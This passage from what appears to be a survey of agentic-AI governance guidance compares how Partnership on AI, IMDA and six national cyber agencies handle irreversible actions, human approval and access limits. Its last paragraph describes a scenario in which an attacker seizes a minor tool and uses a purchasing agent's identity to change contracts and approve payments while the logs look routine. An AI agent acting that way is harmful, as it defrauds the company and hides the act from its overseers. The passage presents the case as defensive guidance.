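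The report lists sending payments, sending messages, and deleting or overwriting data as irreversible. It counts actions as reversible if they happen in a test environment or go through outside services that allow reversal under certain conditions. These are sensible defaults, but a deletion in a versioned storage bucket is easy to undo, and a payment made through an outside service may be impossible to recall.

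Partnership on AI uses the three factors mainly to decide where real-time monitoring is most needed. It recommends controls before an action takes effect, during steps, and between steps.

IMDA treats reversibility as one of several factors that affect how much harm an agent's failure could cause. It contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the company. It recommends human approval for permanent deletions, messages and payments, and suggests letting users set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. If a supervisor can't be reached, IMDA recommends that the software block the action by default.

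Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom take a stricter approach in joint guidance announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance also advises organisations to keep people in charge of high-impact or irreversible actions, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

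The agencies recommend limits on access as well as monitoring, and one of their scenarios shows why. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity. The company takes longer to notice because the logs appear to show a trusted agent doing its usual work. If the agent had only been able to prepare payments for someone else to approve, the attacker could not have sent the money through the agent alone, however long the intrusion went unnoticed.
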